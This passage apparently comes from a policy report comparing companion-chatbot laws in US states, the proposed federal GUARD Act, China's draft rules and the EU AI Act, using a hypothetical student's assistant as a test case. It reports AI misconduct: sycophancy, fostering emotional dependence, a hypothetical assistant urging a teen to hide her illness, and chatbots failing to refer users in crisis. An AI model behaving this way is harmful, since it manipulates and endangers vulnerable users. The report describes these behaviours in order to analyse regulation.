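The twelve laws differ in how often companies must tell users that they are talking to an AI. New York's notice must appear at the start of an interaction, but no more than once a day, and at least every three hours while the interaction continues, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025). SB 243 requires a notice to adults only if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), a policy newsletter that predates Hawaii's law, compares the intervals:

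| Reminder | States |
|---|---|
| Every three hours for all users | Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island |
| Every three hours, for minors only | California, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon |
| Every three hours for adults and every hour for minors | Connecticut, Washington |

A reminder every three hours appears only in very long sessions. If the student talks to her assistant for 90 minutes every night, she will see one reminder a night in Washington but none in Oregon, even though she spends more than ten hours a week with it.

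Every law also requires a protocol for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and most of them make this a condition of offering the chatbot. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* (Public.Law) makes it unlawful to provide an AI companion without a protocol for taking "reasonable efforts" to detect such statements and for referring the user to a crisis service. A company with no protocol therefore breaks the law even if none of its users is ever in danger. California also requires the protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content, so a company there must monitor the chatbot's messages as well as the user's.

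Some states have gone further. Connecticut and Rhode Island extend the protocol to threats against other people or imminent violence, and Georgia and Washington include self-harm related to eating disorders. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require an escalation procedure for people who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. Oregon's rule is the most specific. It requires companies to use clinical best practices to decide what their chatbots do when a user remains suicidal after receiving a hotline number. Under the simpler laws, a chatbot that only repeats the same number may comply even if it does little to help the user.

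From July 2027, California's SB 243 will also require operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they issued, and the state's Office of Suicide Prevention must publish data from the reports. The numbers will be hard to compare, since a company that detects crises badly will report few referrals. But the reports should give the public its first regular figures on how often people in danger turn to chatbots.

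### California's Adam's Law

SB 243 imposed fairly mild duties on companies with young users. In 2025 Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, and promised to work on another one. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, then joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure on chatbots, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023* (2026). They paused the measure after other groups objected that the legislature should handle the matter. Legislators then built on its framework to write SB 1119, or Adam's Law, which Newsom signed on September 10, 2026.

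The new law keeps SB 243's definition, but an operator can no longer avoid the protections for minors by not knowing which users are minors. It must either determine each user's age or give the protections to everyone. For apps, Eichen and Leong expect operators to rely mostly on an age signal from the phone's operating system. For websites, the attorney general's proposed regulations would accept facial age estimation, government identification and some cryptographic methods, but not a user's own statement of age.

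If an operator admits minors, GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), which reproduces the statute, lists default settings that only a parent can change:

- no persistent memory of earlier conversations
- no push notifications
- at most one hour in a continuous session
- at most two hours a day across all of the operator's companion chatbots

The memory rule is looser for users aged 16 and over. They can return to a stored conversation if the operator does not use it to build a lasting profile. The text also seems to let operators leave memory on by default for this age group if they have effective controls, such as blocking recall of topics they have identified as risky for minors. For example, the student's assistant might remember that she struggles with chemistry but not that she skips meals.

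An operator must also take reasonable measures against fourteen kinds of conduct towards minors. Several concern dependence: encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship, discouraging breaks, and giving flattery out of proportion to the context. To support its concern about flattery, the Assembly committee cites a Stanford study in which AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did. AB 2023, a parallel bill that the committee was analysing, defined sycophancy by its purpose or effect of increasing engagement, which a plaintiff would struggle to prove without the company's usage data. The enacted wording is easier to apply because a judge can read the conversation and decide whether the praise was excessive.

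Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, the operator must assess its risks to children and take reasonable steps to reduce them. An independent auditor must check compliance by 2029, or before release if the chatbot is released later. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from audits until 2032. If an operator knows that a child seriously harmed herself because of conversations with the chatbot, it must keep the relevant records for at least three years, a year longer than New Jersey's bill would normally allow.

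Adam's Law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and deletes SB 243's specific duties towards minors, but most of the replacements don't start until July 1. As the two laws are written, operators will have no duty during those six months to remind a known minor to take a break, and no specific duty to prevent sexually explicit images. The crisis protocol will continue to apply to everyone. The gap looks like a drafting mistake, and companies may well keep the old protections while they prepare for the new ones.

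### New York's twelve unsafe features

New York's second law, which Governor Hochul signed on October 28, 2026, bans features instead of requiring reasonable measures. A company may not provide any of twelve "unsafe AI companion features" to a user unless it has checked that the user is an adult. An adult who refuses the age check must get the restricted version. The company has to offer at least one age-check method that doesn't use government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the company. The bill's text gives January 1, 2027 as the start date, but Bot Mutiny found a news report giving June 1 and warns that an approval memo may have changed the date.

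Some of the banned features, such as promoting self-harm or encouraging a child to keep conversations secret, would worry almost any parent. Others are common in ordinary use. The chatbot may not flatter the user, offer anything framed as its personal opinion, or imply that it has a professional relationship with the user or authority over her. It may not use information about her health or personal matters from any previous session, or from more than twelve hours earlier.

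This would remove most of what made the student's assistant her confidant. It could also make the assistant a worse tutor. If it calls itself her chemistry tutor, it arguably implies a professional relationship. It could remember which equations she got wrong last week, but perhaps not that she was too anxious to finish the test. It is also unclear how a company can comply with an absolute ban on flattery, since no training method guarantees that a model will never call a teenager's mediocre essay brilliant. But the law defines the banned items as design features, so a company could argue that one stray compliment does not prove it designed its chatbot to flatter. A pattern of flattery across thousands of chats would be much stronger evidence.

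In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, published by a technology think tank, Ambrose (2026) argues against carrying age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans over from social media law, and favors transparency, parental controls and narrow safeguards against documented harms. This criticism applies to parts of New York's list, such as the rule on opinions, but it is weaker against the rule on secrecy, which is already a narrow safeguard.

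### Connecticut and Colorado: two standards for prevention

According to Tobey and colleagues, Connecticut's ban applies if it is reasonably foreseeable that a chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions with minors, which include offering mental health services, with narrow exceptions. It applies however hard the company tried to prevent those interactions. California's vetoed AB 1064 had a very similar test, which covered any companion chatbot "foreseeably capable" of specified harmful behaviour.

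Suppose a company simulates 10,000 conversations between its assistant and a teenager, and four contain a prohibited kind of exchange. Under a standard of reasonable measures, the company can cite a 99.96% success rate. Under Connecticut law, the four failures show that the assistant is capable of the harm, and the company's own report makes a recurrence foreseeable. At a million conversations a day, the same rate would produce 400 daily failures, so legislators had some reason to regard even a low rate as unacceptable, although no language model is likely to reach zero.

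A strict reading might also make companies wary of testing, because every failure they record is evidence against them. But avoiding tests would still be risky, because "reasonably" means that a court would consider what a sensible company should have expected, and by now any chatbot company should expect occasional failures. A court could make the standard workable by reading "capable" as capable in ordinary use by a minor, not after hours of deliberate manipulation.

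Colorado, by contrast, judges companies by their efforts at prevention. They must take "technically feasible measures" against certain sexual content and "reasonable measures" against responses that simulate emotional dependence. On August 11, 2026, the state's attorney general proposed rules to explain both terms. The attorney general would consider which safeguards were available, how well they worked, and whether the company had effectively tested and monitored its system, fixed the problems it found and kept records. The same report of four failures in 10,000 could therefore help a company in Colorado if it then tried to fix them.

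Public comments on the proposal were due by October 26. Tobey and colleagues expect the final rules to influence courts and regulators elsewhere, because no other state has comparable guidance on its companion law. If the final rules keep these factors, a careful company will have a fairly clear idea of what to do. But a company might still produce the paperwork without making its chatbot safe, so the rules' effect will depend largely on how closely the attorney general examines whether the safeguards worked.

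### Who enforces the duties, and for how much

In New York, only the attorney general can enforce either law. The first carries penalties of up to $15,000 a day for a violation. Knobbe Martens notes that it is unclear whether one unlawful companion with ten users counts as one violation or ten. The second allows up to $25,000 per violation and lets the attorney general seek damages, the return of profits and the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data. According to Bot Mutiny, the bill originally let injured users sue for punitive damages, but the signed version does not.

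California still allows private lawsuits, but Adam's Law has no equivalent of SB 243's minimum of $1,000 per violation. Under Adam's Law, a child must prove actual harm. Emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious emotional distress, and financial harm only if it exceeds $1,000. The student's depression would probably qualify, but the $400 her assistant spent would not. Thirty missed break reminders might have been worth $30,000 to her under SB 243, but under Adam's Law she would get nothing for them unless she could show that their absence had made her ill.

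Public prosecutors have much more power under the new law and can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. If a company negligently left memory switched on for 100,000 younger children, the maximum penalty would be $500 million. A large company will take that seriously, but none of the money would go to the children. Among the other states' laws, Oregon's SB 1546 includes a private right of action, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

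### China's approach

In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for human-like interactive AI services. The draft covers services that simulate human personality, thinking and communication and that interact emotionally with users. This definition is closest to the one in the amended GUARD Act, since both combine a human manner with emotional interaction.

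The draft would require a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use, and a guardian's consent before a minor uses a service for emotional companionship. Its most demanding rule would require a human employee to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact if a user explicitly threatens suicide. The American state laws mostly require only a referral, and even Adam's Law lets a company choose between notifying a linked parent and giving the child direct access to a crisis line. A human takeover might save someone who would ignore a hotline number, but it also means that strangers at the company read the most private conversations on the service, and some people would stop confiding in it if they knew. The final rules may differ on any of these points.

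### Congress and the state laws

The GUARD Act has more support than most AI bills. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on April 30, 2026 (law firm Covington, 2026). It has been on the Senate's calendar since May 11, but the full Senate has not yet voted on it.

In late June the House separately passed a package of online child safety measures by a large majority, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). In August a Senate committee advanced four bills, which cover chatbots as well as addictive design. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators called the House package "toothless". Other senators introduced more chatbot bills over the summer, including the SAFE KIDS Act, which Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children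 from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes as a comprehensive federal framework. Like the AI LEAD Act, all of these bills will expire in early January unless they become law first.

Companies would prefer one national rule to a dozen state ones, and Ambrose warns that a patchwork would complicate compliance without doing much to protect children. MultiState is less worried because the states have copied much from one another. MultiState seems right about duties, since a company that follows the strictest disclosure schedule and crisis protocol will satisfy most other states' requirements. The definitions, Connecticut's ban and New York's list of features are harder to reconcile.

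Attempts to override state AI laws have had little success in Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for federal legislation that would override many of these laws, but not state child safety protections. The GUARD Act would preserve any state law that protects chatbot users at least as well as the Act does. The rules for minors therefore look fairly secure from federal override. Duties that protect adults, such as New York's three-hour notice, would be more vulnerable if Congress adopted the order's proposal.

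## Exemptions for tools, and how general assistants are classified

Legislators who define companion chatbots broadly usually add exemptions for systems they regard as tools. The law's duties don't apply to an exempt system even if it fits the main definition, so the wording of an exemption can matter as much as the definition. The usual wording works well for a system that does one job, but it is much harder to apply to a general assistant, which the same student may use for both chemistry homework and comfort.

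### Customer service, productivity and research

California's SB 243 exempts a bot that is "used only for" customer service, running a business, internal research, technical assistance, or "productivity and analysis related to source information". The last phrase is unclear, but it may refer to tools that summarise documents a user has uploaded. In that case, a calendar assistant that doesn't work from documents might not qualify.

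The law also doesn't specify whose use counts. If the business's use counts, an airline's service bot stays exempt when a passenger tells it about her divorce, because the airline still uses it only to serve customers. If the passenger's use counts, that one conversation could end the exemption. The first reading is more sensible, since otherwise any user could change a bot's legal status by changing the subject. But a shop can build its service bot on a general language model, and if the bot will discuss a break-up for an hour, it is doing more than customer service under either reading. The law firm Crowell & Moring's commentary *California’s Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* warns that the definition may capture website chatbots and virtual assistants with innocuous purposes. Knobbe Martens advises businesses that build someone else's AI into their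 own products to check whether the result is a companion.

The Future of Privacy Forum points out that chatbots often serve several purposes, and that many bills don't specify whether a chatbot is exempt when its primary purpose is on the list but its other purposes are not. The word "only" in California's exemption suggests that a listed primary purpose is not enough. The student's assistant would therefore not be exempt, even if nine-tenths of her conversations with it were about schoolwork.

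New York's first companion law has a primary-purpose test for some tools. New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025) exempts systems that a business uses "solely" for customer service or internal purposes, and any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency improvements or for research or technical assistance. The maker of the student's assistant would argue that the second exemption describes its product exactly. It would have to prove that the assistant was both designed and marketed primarily for such uses, but it writes the advertisements and most of the design documents. If these all describe a study aid, the exemption could apply no matter how many users confide in the assistant at night.

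The second New York law, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), closes that route. To qualify for the exemption, a company must offer the chatbot "solely" for customer service, or for efficiency, research or technical assistance. The chatbot must also be "unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose", unless it is for a business's internal use. An official can test this second condition by asking a shop's chatbot about heartbreak, without seeing any of the shop's documents.

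This test is easy to apply, but a language model is hard to get through it because the model's limits are seldom absolute. A shop can instruct its bot to discuss only orders and refunds, and a persistent teenager may still get it to write a poem. A judge could reasonably read "unable" as unable in ordinary use. A shop that wanted certainty could go back to scripted answers, which are not generative AI and so fall outside the law, but its customers would probably get worse help.

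### Video games and voice assistants

California exempts a bot in a video game if its replies are limited to the game and it "cannot" discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or keep up a dialogue on unrelated topics. A scripted innkeeper easily qualifies, but one built on a language model doesn't if players can get it to talk about depression. A character in a game about grief apparently doesn't qualify either if it discusses mental health as part of the story. Even without the exemption, these characters count as companions only if the state or a plaintiff shows that they can meet a user's social needs.

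New York's first law has no exemption for games and hardly needs one, because it covers only systems that ask users unprompted about their feelings, and few game characters do. The second law also lacks an exemption, which matters more because its definition is so broad. The first of its twelve banned features is output suggesting that the chatbot is a real or fictional character "that is human, alive, or experiences human emotions". A blacksmith in a game who says he misses his brother would therefore be off limits to minors if AI generated the line, but not if it was scripted. The legislators were probably thinking of apps like Character.AI.

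A third New York law, which covers online platforms used by minors and takes effect in January 2027, has a better exemption for games. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1539* excludes game characters whose interactions are "strictly constrained" to the fiction and who do not start, encourage or sustain talk about the player's real life or emotions. But this exclusion applies only to the platform law, so the blacksmith character could be exempt there and still be banned for minors under the companion law.

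California's exemption for voice assistants covers a "stand-alone consumer electronic device", such as a kitchen speaker that sets timers. The student's voice assistant is an app on her phone, so it does not qualify. An exempt device must also not sustain a relationship across interactions or produce outputs "likely to elicit emotional responses". A device that meets those conditions would rarely meet the main definition anyway. The exemption may reassure manufacturers, but it will stop applying if they give their speakers a memory and a warmer conversational style.

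### Chatbots inside another service

The most disputed exemption concerns where a chatbot is located. In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook*, an article from a news site on AI policy, compared bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska. All six closely resembled a bill that Oregon had just passed, but with changes that favoured companies:

- Every bill except Georgia's exempted chatbots housed within another service.
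- The bills restricted lawsuits by injured users, and the strictest left enforcement entirely to the attorney general.
- They limited when a company had to treat somebody as a minor. Arizona's protections covered only "an account holder who is a minor", so a child using a chatbot without an account would get none.

Google publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to Hawaii's text at a hearing. Marjorie Connolly of The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, told Transformer that technology lobbyists supply complete bills and use proxy groups to imitate local support. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, an industry group whose members include Google and OpenAI, had not seen any model bill but said Google had been "consistent on what they want to see". Google's support for three of the bills makes its influence more plausible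 than similar wording alone would, which is weak evidence of lobbying because states often copy from one another and campaigners also write model bills.

All of these states except Arizona now have chatbot laws. In September 2026 an NPR investigation into Google's part in the drafting found that some of the enacted laws exempt most of the popular chatbots.

Colorado's text only partly supports that finding. The definition in the Colorado General Assembly's summary of the enacted law, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), clearly fits ChatGPT, Claude and the Gemini app. The exemption for chatbots inside other services narrowed as the bill advanced. The General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment*, adopted on May 5, exempts a feature within another application, website or program if it is "not designed to simulate emotional companionship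 or encourage emotionally dependent interaction". It does not exempt features of social media platforms, so Meta's assistant on Instagram would be covered by the law.

The amendment exempts something from the definition of a conversational AI service only if it "is not a conversational artificial intelligence service". If that condition applies to the embedded chatbot, the exemption is circular and exempts nothing. A court would probably apply it to the surrounding program instead. An assistant inside a search engine could then be exempt, because a search engine is not a conversational service, but a homework mode inside the ChatGPT app could not.

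The Senate passed four more amendments three days later, so the exemption may have changed again before the governor signed the bill on May 29. But the official summary of the final law repeats the two-part definition of "operator" from the same committee amendment, which suggests that the rest of that amendment survived too.

NPR's finding is easier to accept for a law that exempts embedded chatbots without Colorado's limits. Such a law could leave out Gemini in Gmail and Meta's assistant in WhatsApp, which reach enormous numbers of people. It would still cover the same companies' separate chatbot apps, unless a court accepted that every chatbot on a website is a feature "within" a web interface. That argument is weak because the exemption requires *another* application or interface, and a chatbot's own website is not another service. New York's first law, which is outside Transformer's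 group, may exempt more of the popular chatbots because of its wording on design and marketing.

Where a chatbot appears doesn't reliably show what it does. If the student's assistant were available both as an app and as a button in a search engine, she could have the same conversation through either, with the same model and the same memory. Colorado would require a crisis protocol for the app but perhaps not for the button. A company could also move a popular chatbot into a larger program, and the state would then have to prove that the company designed it to encourage dependence. New York's platform law does nearly the opposite by creating a category, the "integrated AI companion", for companions that are features of a covered platform.

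### ChatGPT, Gemini and similar assistants

General assistants are probably companion chatbots in California. In a July 2026 analysis for the California Legislature, committee staff concluded that "General purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini can also be companion chatbots". They pointed out that many such models speak in the first person, use emotional language, recall earlier chats and flatter their users, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced that ChatGPT could "act like a friend". A staff analysis does not bind a court, but judges sometimes consult one when a statute is unclear. This one has some weight because legislators received it before they passed Adam's Law, which adopts SB 243's definition unchanged.

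Private lawyers mostly agree. ZwillGen, a law firm, presumes that the definition is meant to cover most general-purpose language models. It considers a model likely covered if a user can prompt it to show human-like qualities and it can sustain an exchange over several turns. This reading is slightly too broad, because the statute refers to a relationship across multiple *interactions*, and several turns of one conversation may count as only one.

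Adam's Law adds two exclusions, which depend on who supplies the chatbot. According to the text on GovBuddy, the law does not apply to a university or college that offers a companion chatbot exclusively for educational settings, or to an organisation that offers one exclusively to its personnel for work. High schools are not excluded, so the law could apply to the student's school if it supplied her assistant. A 17-year-old in her first year at university could use the same assistant without any of the law's protections if the university supplied it and limited it to educational use.

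In New York the answer differs between the two laws. Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, another law firm's commentary, reads the first law as covering chatbots that "act as" companions as well as those designed to be companions. This reading fits the law's purpose, but it gives little weight to the word "designed" in the definition, or to the exemption for systems that companies primarily design and market for research or efficiency. Altman's remark about friendship would help the attorney general argue that the exemption does not apply, though one remark may not outweigh years of advertising about work and study. Under the second law a general assistant has no realistic exemption, because it can respond on almost any topic.

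No court appears to have decided whether a general assistant is a companion under any of these laws.

### The case for narrow scope, and the replies

Industry groups argue that broad definitions burden tools that harm nobody. In the 2025 fight over California's AB 1064, Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress wrote, "You'd be hard-pressed to find an AI tool that doesn't fit that definition". Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* reports that he feared a chilling effect on educational tools for children, and that a new coalition of AI startups made this argument prominently in its advertisements. The coalition, led by the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, later argued that SB 1119 would impose disproportionate costs on startups.

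The objection is strongest when a law imposes heavy duties or a ban on systems that meet its definition. A three-person company that makes an algebra tutor can add a crisis referral in an afternoon, but it may struggle to pay for a risk assessment, and under the GUARD Act it could lose all its users under 18. This is a good argument for lighter duties on small companies and simple tools, but a weaker one for exempting general assistants, whose makers include some of the richest companies in the world.

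The second argument concerns privacy, because a company that must protect minors has to know which users are minors. Bagchi told Transformer that "There's no way to verify a user is a minor without being privacy invasive". He was objecting to Hawaii's bill, which applied its rules for children when a company had "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user was a minor. Other critics said the same kind of wording was too weak. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition called it a "technical loophole", because a company could strongly suspect that a user was a child and still do nothing.

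Bagchi's claim is too absolute. Under a system created by the California Legislature, parents set a child's age on a phone or computer, and the device sends apps only the user's age bracket, one of four. This depends on parents entering the age honestly, but it does not require a child to show a chatbot company her face or passport. An operator in California can also avoid age checks by giving every user the protections for minors, though many adults would dislike a two-hour daily limit. The most basic duty, referring suicidal users to a crisis service, does not depend on age.

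The third argument is that companions do some good. *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation*, from the technology think tank ITIF, describes them as a safe place to try out parts of one's personality and as nonjudgmental tutors. Companions are also available when a lonely person has nobody else to talk to. ITIF accepts that companions can tell users what they want to hear and encourage one-sided attachments. But it opposes bans for minors, such as one proposed in Minnesota, partly because children can get around them with a parent's details or a VPN, which hides their location.

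These benefits are a reason to be careful with bans, but they don't show that the laws should cover fewer chatbots. A lonely teenager can keep her companion under a law that requires it to say it is an AI and refer her to a hotline. ITIF itself calls clear disclosures a much more reasonable approach than sweeping restrictions. The objection applies more strongly to the GUARD Act, which would take the companion away.

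Critics of the exemptions reply that popular assistants also contribute to the harm. The committee analysis for the California Legislature lists eight cases in which a chatbot allegedly contributed to self-harm, suicide or violence involving teenagers and young adults, six concerning ChatGPT and two concerning Character.AI. A companion law that exempted general assistants would therefore miss most of the cases presented to legislators. The counts don't show that ChatGPT is more dangerous than Character.AI, since far more people use ChatGPT and most of the details are still allegations.

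Americans for Responsible Innovation cites a test of the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI built for teenagers. Common Sense Media, which had worked with OpenAI on the ballot measure earlier in the year, rated the chatbot an "unacceptable risk" in October 2026. In conversations about suicide, eating disorders and impaired reality, it did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional. A crisis protocol is meant to fix this failure, so it is hard to justify exempting a chatbot from that duty because its maker sells it for homework. More broadly, Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance told Transformer he fears that legislators who pass a weak law will feel they have fixed the problem, while "the protections are still not there for minors".

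### Five systems under the main laws

The table applies each law to the student's assistant and four other systems. The Replika-type app remembers its users and asks about their feelings. The shop's bot and the game character run on language models, and their makers have instructed the bot to stay on the subject of the shop and the character to stay within the story. The search assistant answers follow-up questions but does not remember earlier sessions. The Colorado column uses the Senate committee's version of the exemption, and the GUARD Act column uses the amended bill.

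| System | California | New York, first law | New York, second law | Colorado | GUARD Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's assistant | Probably covered: not "used only for" exempt purposes | Uncertain: "unprompted" questions; "primarily designed and marketed" | Covered: not "unable to respond" on other topics | Covered: "primarily simulates human conversation" | Probably covered: "emotional disclosures" |
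| Replika-type app | Covered: "social needs" | Covered: "unprompted" emotional questions | Covered: "ongoing, adaptive responses" | Covered: "primarily simulates human conversation" | Covered: lasting affection or attachment |
| Shop's service bot | Exempt: "used only for customer service" | Exempt: "solely for customer service" | Uncertain: "unable to respond" on other topics | Probably exempt: feature within another website | Not covered: no relationship or emotional interaction |
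| Game character | Uncertain: "cannot" discuss mental health | Probably not covered: no talk of "matters personal to the user" | Probably covered: no exemption for games | Probably exempt, unless designed for "emotional companionship" | Uncertain: "fictional character" |
| Search assistant | Probably not covered: no relationship "across multiple interactions" | Probably not covered: does not retain earlier sessions | Covered: not "unable to respond" on other topics | Probably exempt: feature within another program | Uncertain: "emotional disclosures" |

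The laws agree only on how to classify the Replika-type app. The shop's bot is nearly as easy to classify, and in Colorado it has a second defence if it only gives fixed answers, because the enacted definition requires "adaptive" communication. The Colorado bill as introduced covered any textual, visual or aural simulation of conversation.

If an update connected the search assistant to the memory of the company's main chatbot, the assistant could sustain a relationship across interactions, and California's law would probably apply. That law's exemption for tools would not cover the assistant, because people use a search engine for all kinds of purposes. New York's first law might still not apply, because the state would also have to prove that the assistant asks unprompted emotional questions and show that the exemption for research tools does not cover it.

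The GUARD Act is hard to apply to the game character and the search assistant. The character has a lasting persona and presents itself as fictional, as the bill's persona test requires, but to qualify it must also simulate a sustained relationship or an emotional interaction. A character who travels with the player for sixty hours and mourns her defeats may do both, but one who only sells swords does neither. The search assistant has no persona, so its status depends on the bill's phrase about emotional disclosures. If one kind reply to an unhappy user were enough to qualify, the company would have to choose between barring minors from the assistant and training it to answer coldly.

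## How the EU AI Act classifies chatbots and companions

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) has no category for companions, so nobody has to decide whether the student's assistant is one. The Act sorts AI systems by the practices they involve, the purpose their providers intend and the risk of that purpose. It bans a few practices, imposes heavy duties on high-risk systems and requires some other systems to disclose that they are AI. Most systems have no duties under the Act. The European Commission (2025) gives an estimate of 85%, which dates from the drafting of the law.

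The categories can overlap, so a lawyer would have to check the assistant against each one. It is an AI system, because the definition covers any machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as content or recommendations. A shop's bot that only follows hand-written rules would fall outside the Act. The company that markets the assistant is its provider. The student is not a deployer, because that term excludes personal use, but a school that supplied the assistant to its pupils would be one.

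### Banned practices

Article 5 contains two bans that could apply to a chatbot. One covers subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to do something they would not otherwise have done. The other covers systems that distort a person's behaviour by exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. They have applied since February 2, 2025, and a company that breaks them risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

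The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give several examples involving chatbots and talking toys. The guidelines are not binding, as the law firm DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) notes, but they show how the Commission interprets the bans.

| Example | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|
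| A companion app uses emotional cues that make users dependent on it and could lead to suicidal behaviour | Yes |
| A companion has human-like features that make it more engaging, but does not manipulate users into an unhealthy attachment | No |
| A well-being chatbot exploits users' weaknesses and steers them into dangerous amounts of exercise | Yes, even if the provider wanted to improve their health |
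| A therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help users stop smoking | No, because significant harm is unlikely |
| An AI toy rewards children for climbing furniture or handling sharp objects | Yes |

The two companion examples describe apps with much the same features, but one is illegal and the other is legal because of their likely effects on users. A company therefore cannot be sure from the design alone whether its app is legal. It would have to study how the app affects people who use it for months.

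The student's best argument would be that the company broke the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities due to age. The guidelines warn that systems which simulate human emotional responses can exploit children's vulnerabilities by encouraging unhealthy attachment. In 300 of 1,000 replays of the earlier example, the assistant encouraged her to hide her illness. Lack of intent would be a weak defence, because the Act's preamble does not require an intention to cause harm, and the guidelines say that a model can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback. The company would do better to argue that agreeing with a teenager is not exploitation, or that the assistant did not materially change her behaviour.

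A regulator would have an easier task than her parents have in court. It would not have to prove what the assistant did to her on a particular night, because a reasonable likelihood of significant harm is enough. The replays would therefore be directly relevant, but the regulator would still have to show that hiding an illness tends to cause serious harm.

Lonely adults have less protection because the guidelines do not treat loneliness as a "specific social or economic situation", on the grounds that anyone can experience it. A 45-year-old who became dependent on the same assistant would have to rely on the ban on manipulation, unless she had a disability that the assistant exploited. This gap matters because loneliness is one of the main reasons people use companions.

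The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added two bans to the Act in July 2026. It prohibits AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks these bans if it intends its system to produce such material, or if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A general assistant that makes images therefore needs safeguards, whatever use its provider advertises. Legislators could write a similar rule for emotional dependence, though an authority can recognise an illegal image far more easily than an unhealthy attachment.

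### High-risk uses and regulated products

The Act's high-risk list, Annex III, covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Friendship and emotional support are not among them. Because classification under the list depends on a system's intended purpose, the student's nightly conversations do not make her assistant high-risk.

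Her schoolwork might bring the assistant into the high-risk category, because the education entry includes systems that providers intend for evaluating learning outcomes in educational institutions. If the company sold the assistant to her school for marking chemistry tests, it would probably be high-risk, and the provider would have to manage risks, keep technical documentation and allow for human oversight. If it only helped her at home, it probably would not be. The list thus leads to stricter duties for a system that might give her a wrong mark in chemistry than for one that might give her months of bad advice about her illness. There is some reason for this, because a school can use a mark to decide a pupil's future and she cannot simply ignore it, whereas she can close the app. That reason is weaker for someone who has become dependent on the app.

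The other route into the high-risk category, through regulated products and their safety components, could also cover some chatbots. A chatbot that its maker intends for treating depression could qualify as a medical device. Toys, such as a bear that talks to children through a language model, are harder to classify. The Omnibus now defines a safety component as one meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or one whose failure endangers people or property. The preamble excludes systems intended solely for user assistance, convenience or similar functions from the first part of this definition.

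The bear's maker would argue that its chatbot only entertains. A regulator could answer that a chatbot that tells a four-year-old to climb a bookcase has failed in a way that endangers her. The children's rights group 5Rights Foundation opposed an attempt to remove toys from the high-risk rules altogether. In *5Rights’ Coalition help secure EU ban on nudifying AI but gaps remain*, the group welcomes keeping toys in the rules but warns that the narrower definition may leave gaps. The warning seems justified, especially for emotional harm, because a bear that encourages a child to keep secrets may be working as its software usually does. A lawyer could then argue that nothing has failed.

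Even a chatbot that is clearly high-risk may be exempt from the duties for a while. If a provider put the same type and model on the market before the rules start to apply, the rules do not cover it until its design changes significantly. Chatbot companies update their models so often that few could rely on this exemption for long.

### Emotion in a voice and emotion in text

The high-risk list also includes emotion recognition systems, which Article 3 defines as systems that identify or infer people's emotions or intentions "on the basis of their biometric data". Biometric data result from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, which can include the sound of the student's voice but not the content of what she writes.

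The EU AI Act's definition of an emotion recognition system covers only systems that use biometric data. If a user says "I'm fine" in a shaking voice, and a feature that the company built to detect moods concludes that she is sad, that feature is an emotion recognition system. If she instead types that she cries every night and sees no point in going to school, the assistant can reach the same conclusion without biometric data, so the definition does not apply. Under the Commission's guidelines, the definition does cover inferring emotion from the rhythm of someone's keystrokes, but not from the meaning of the text.

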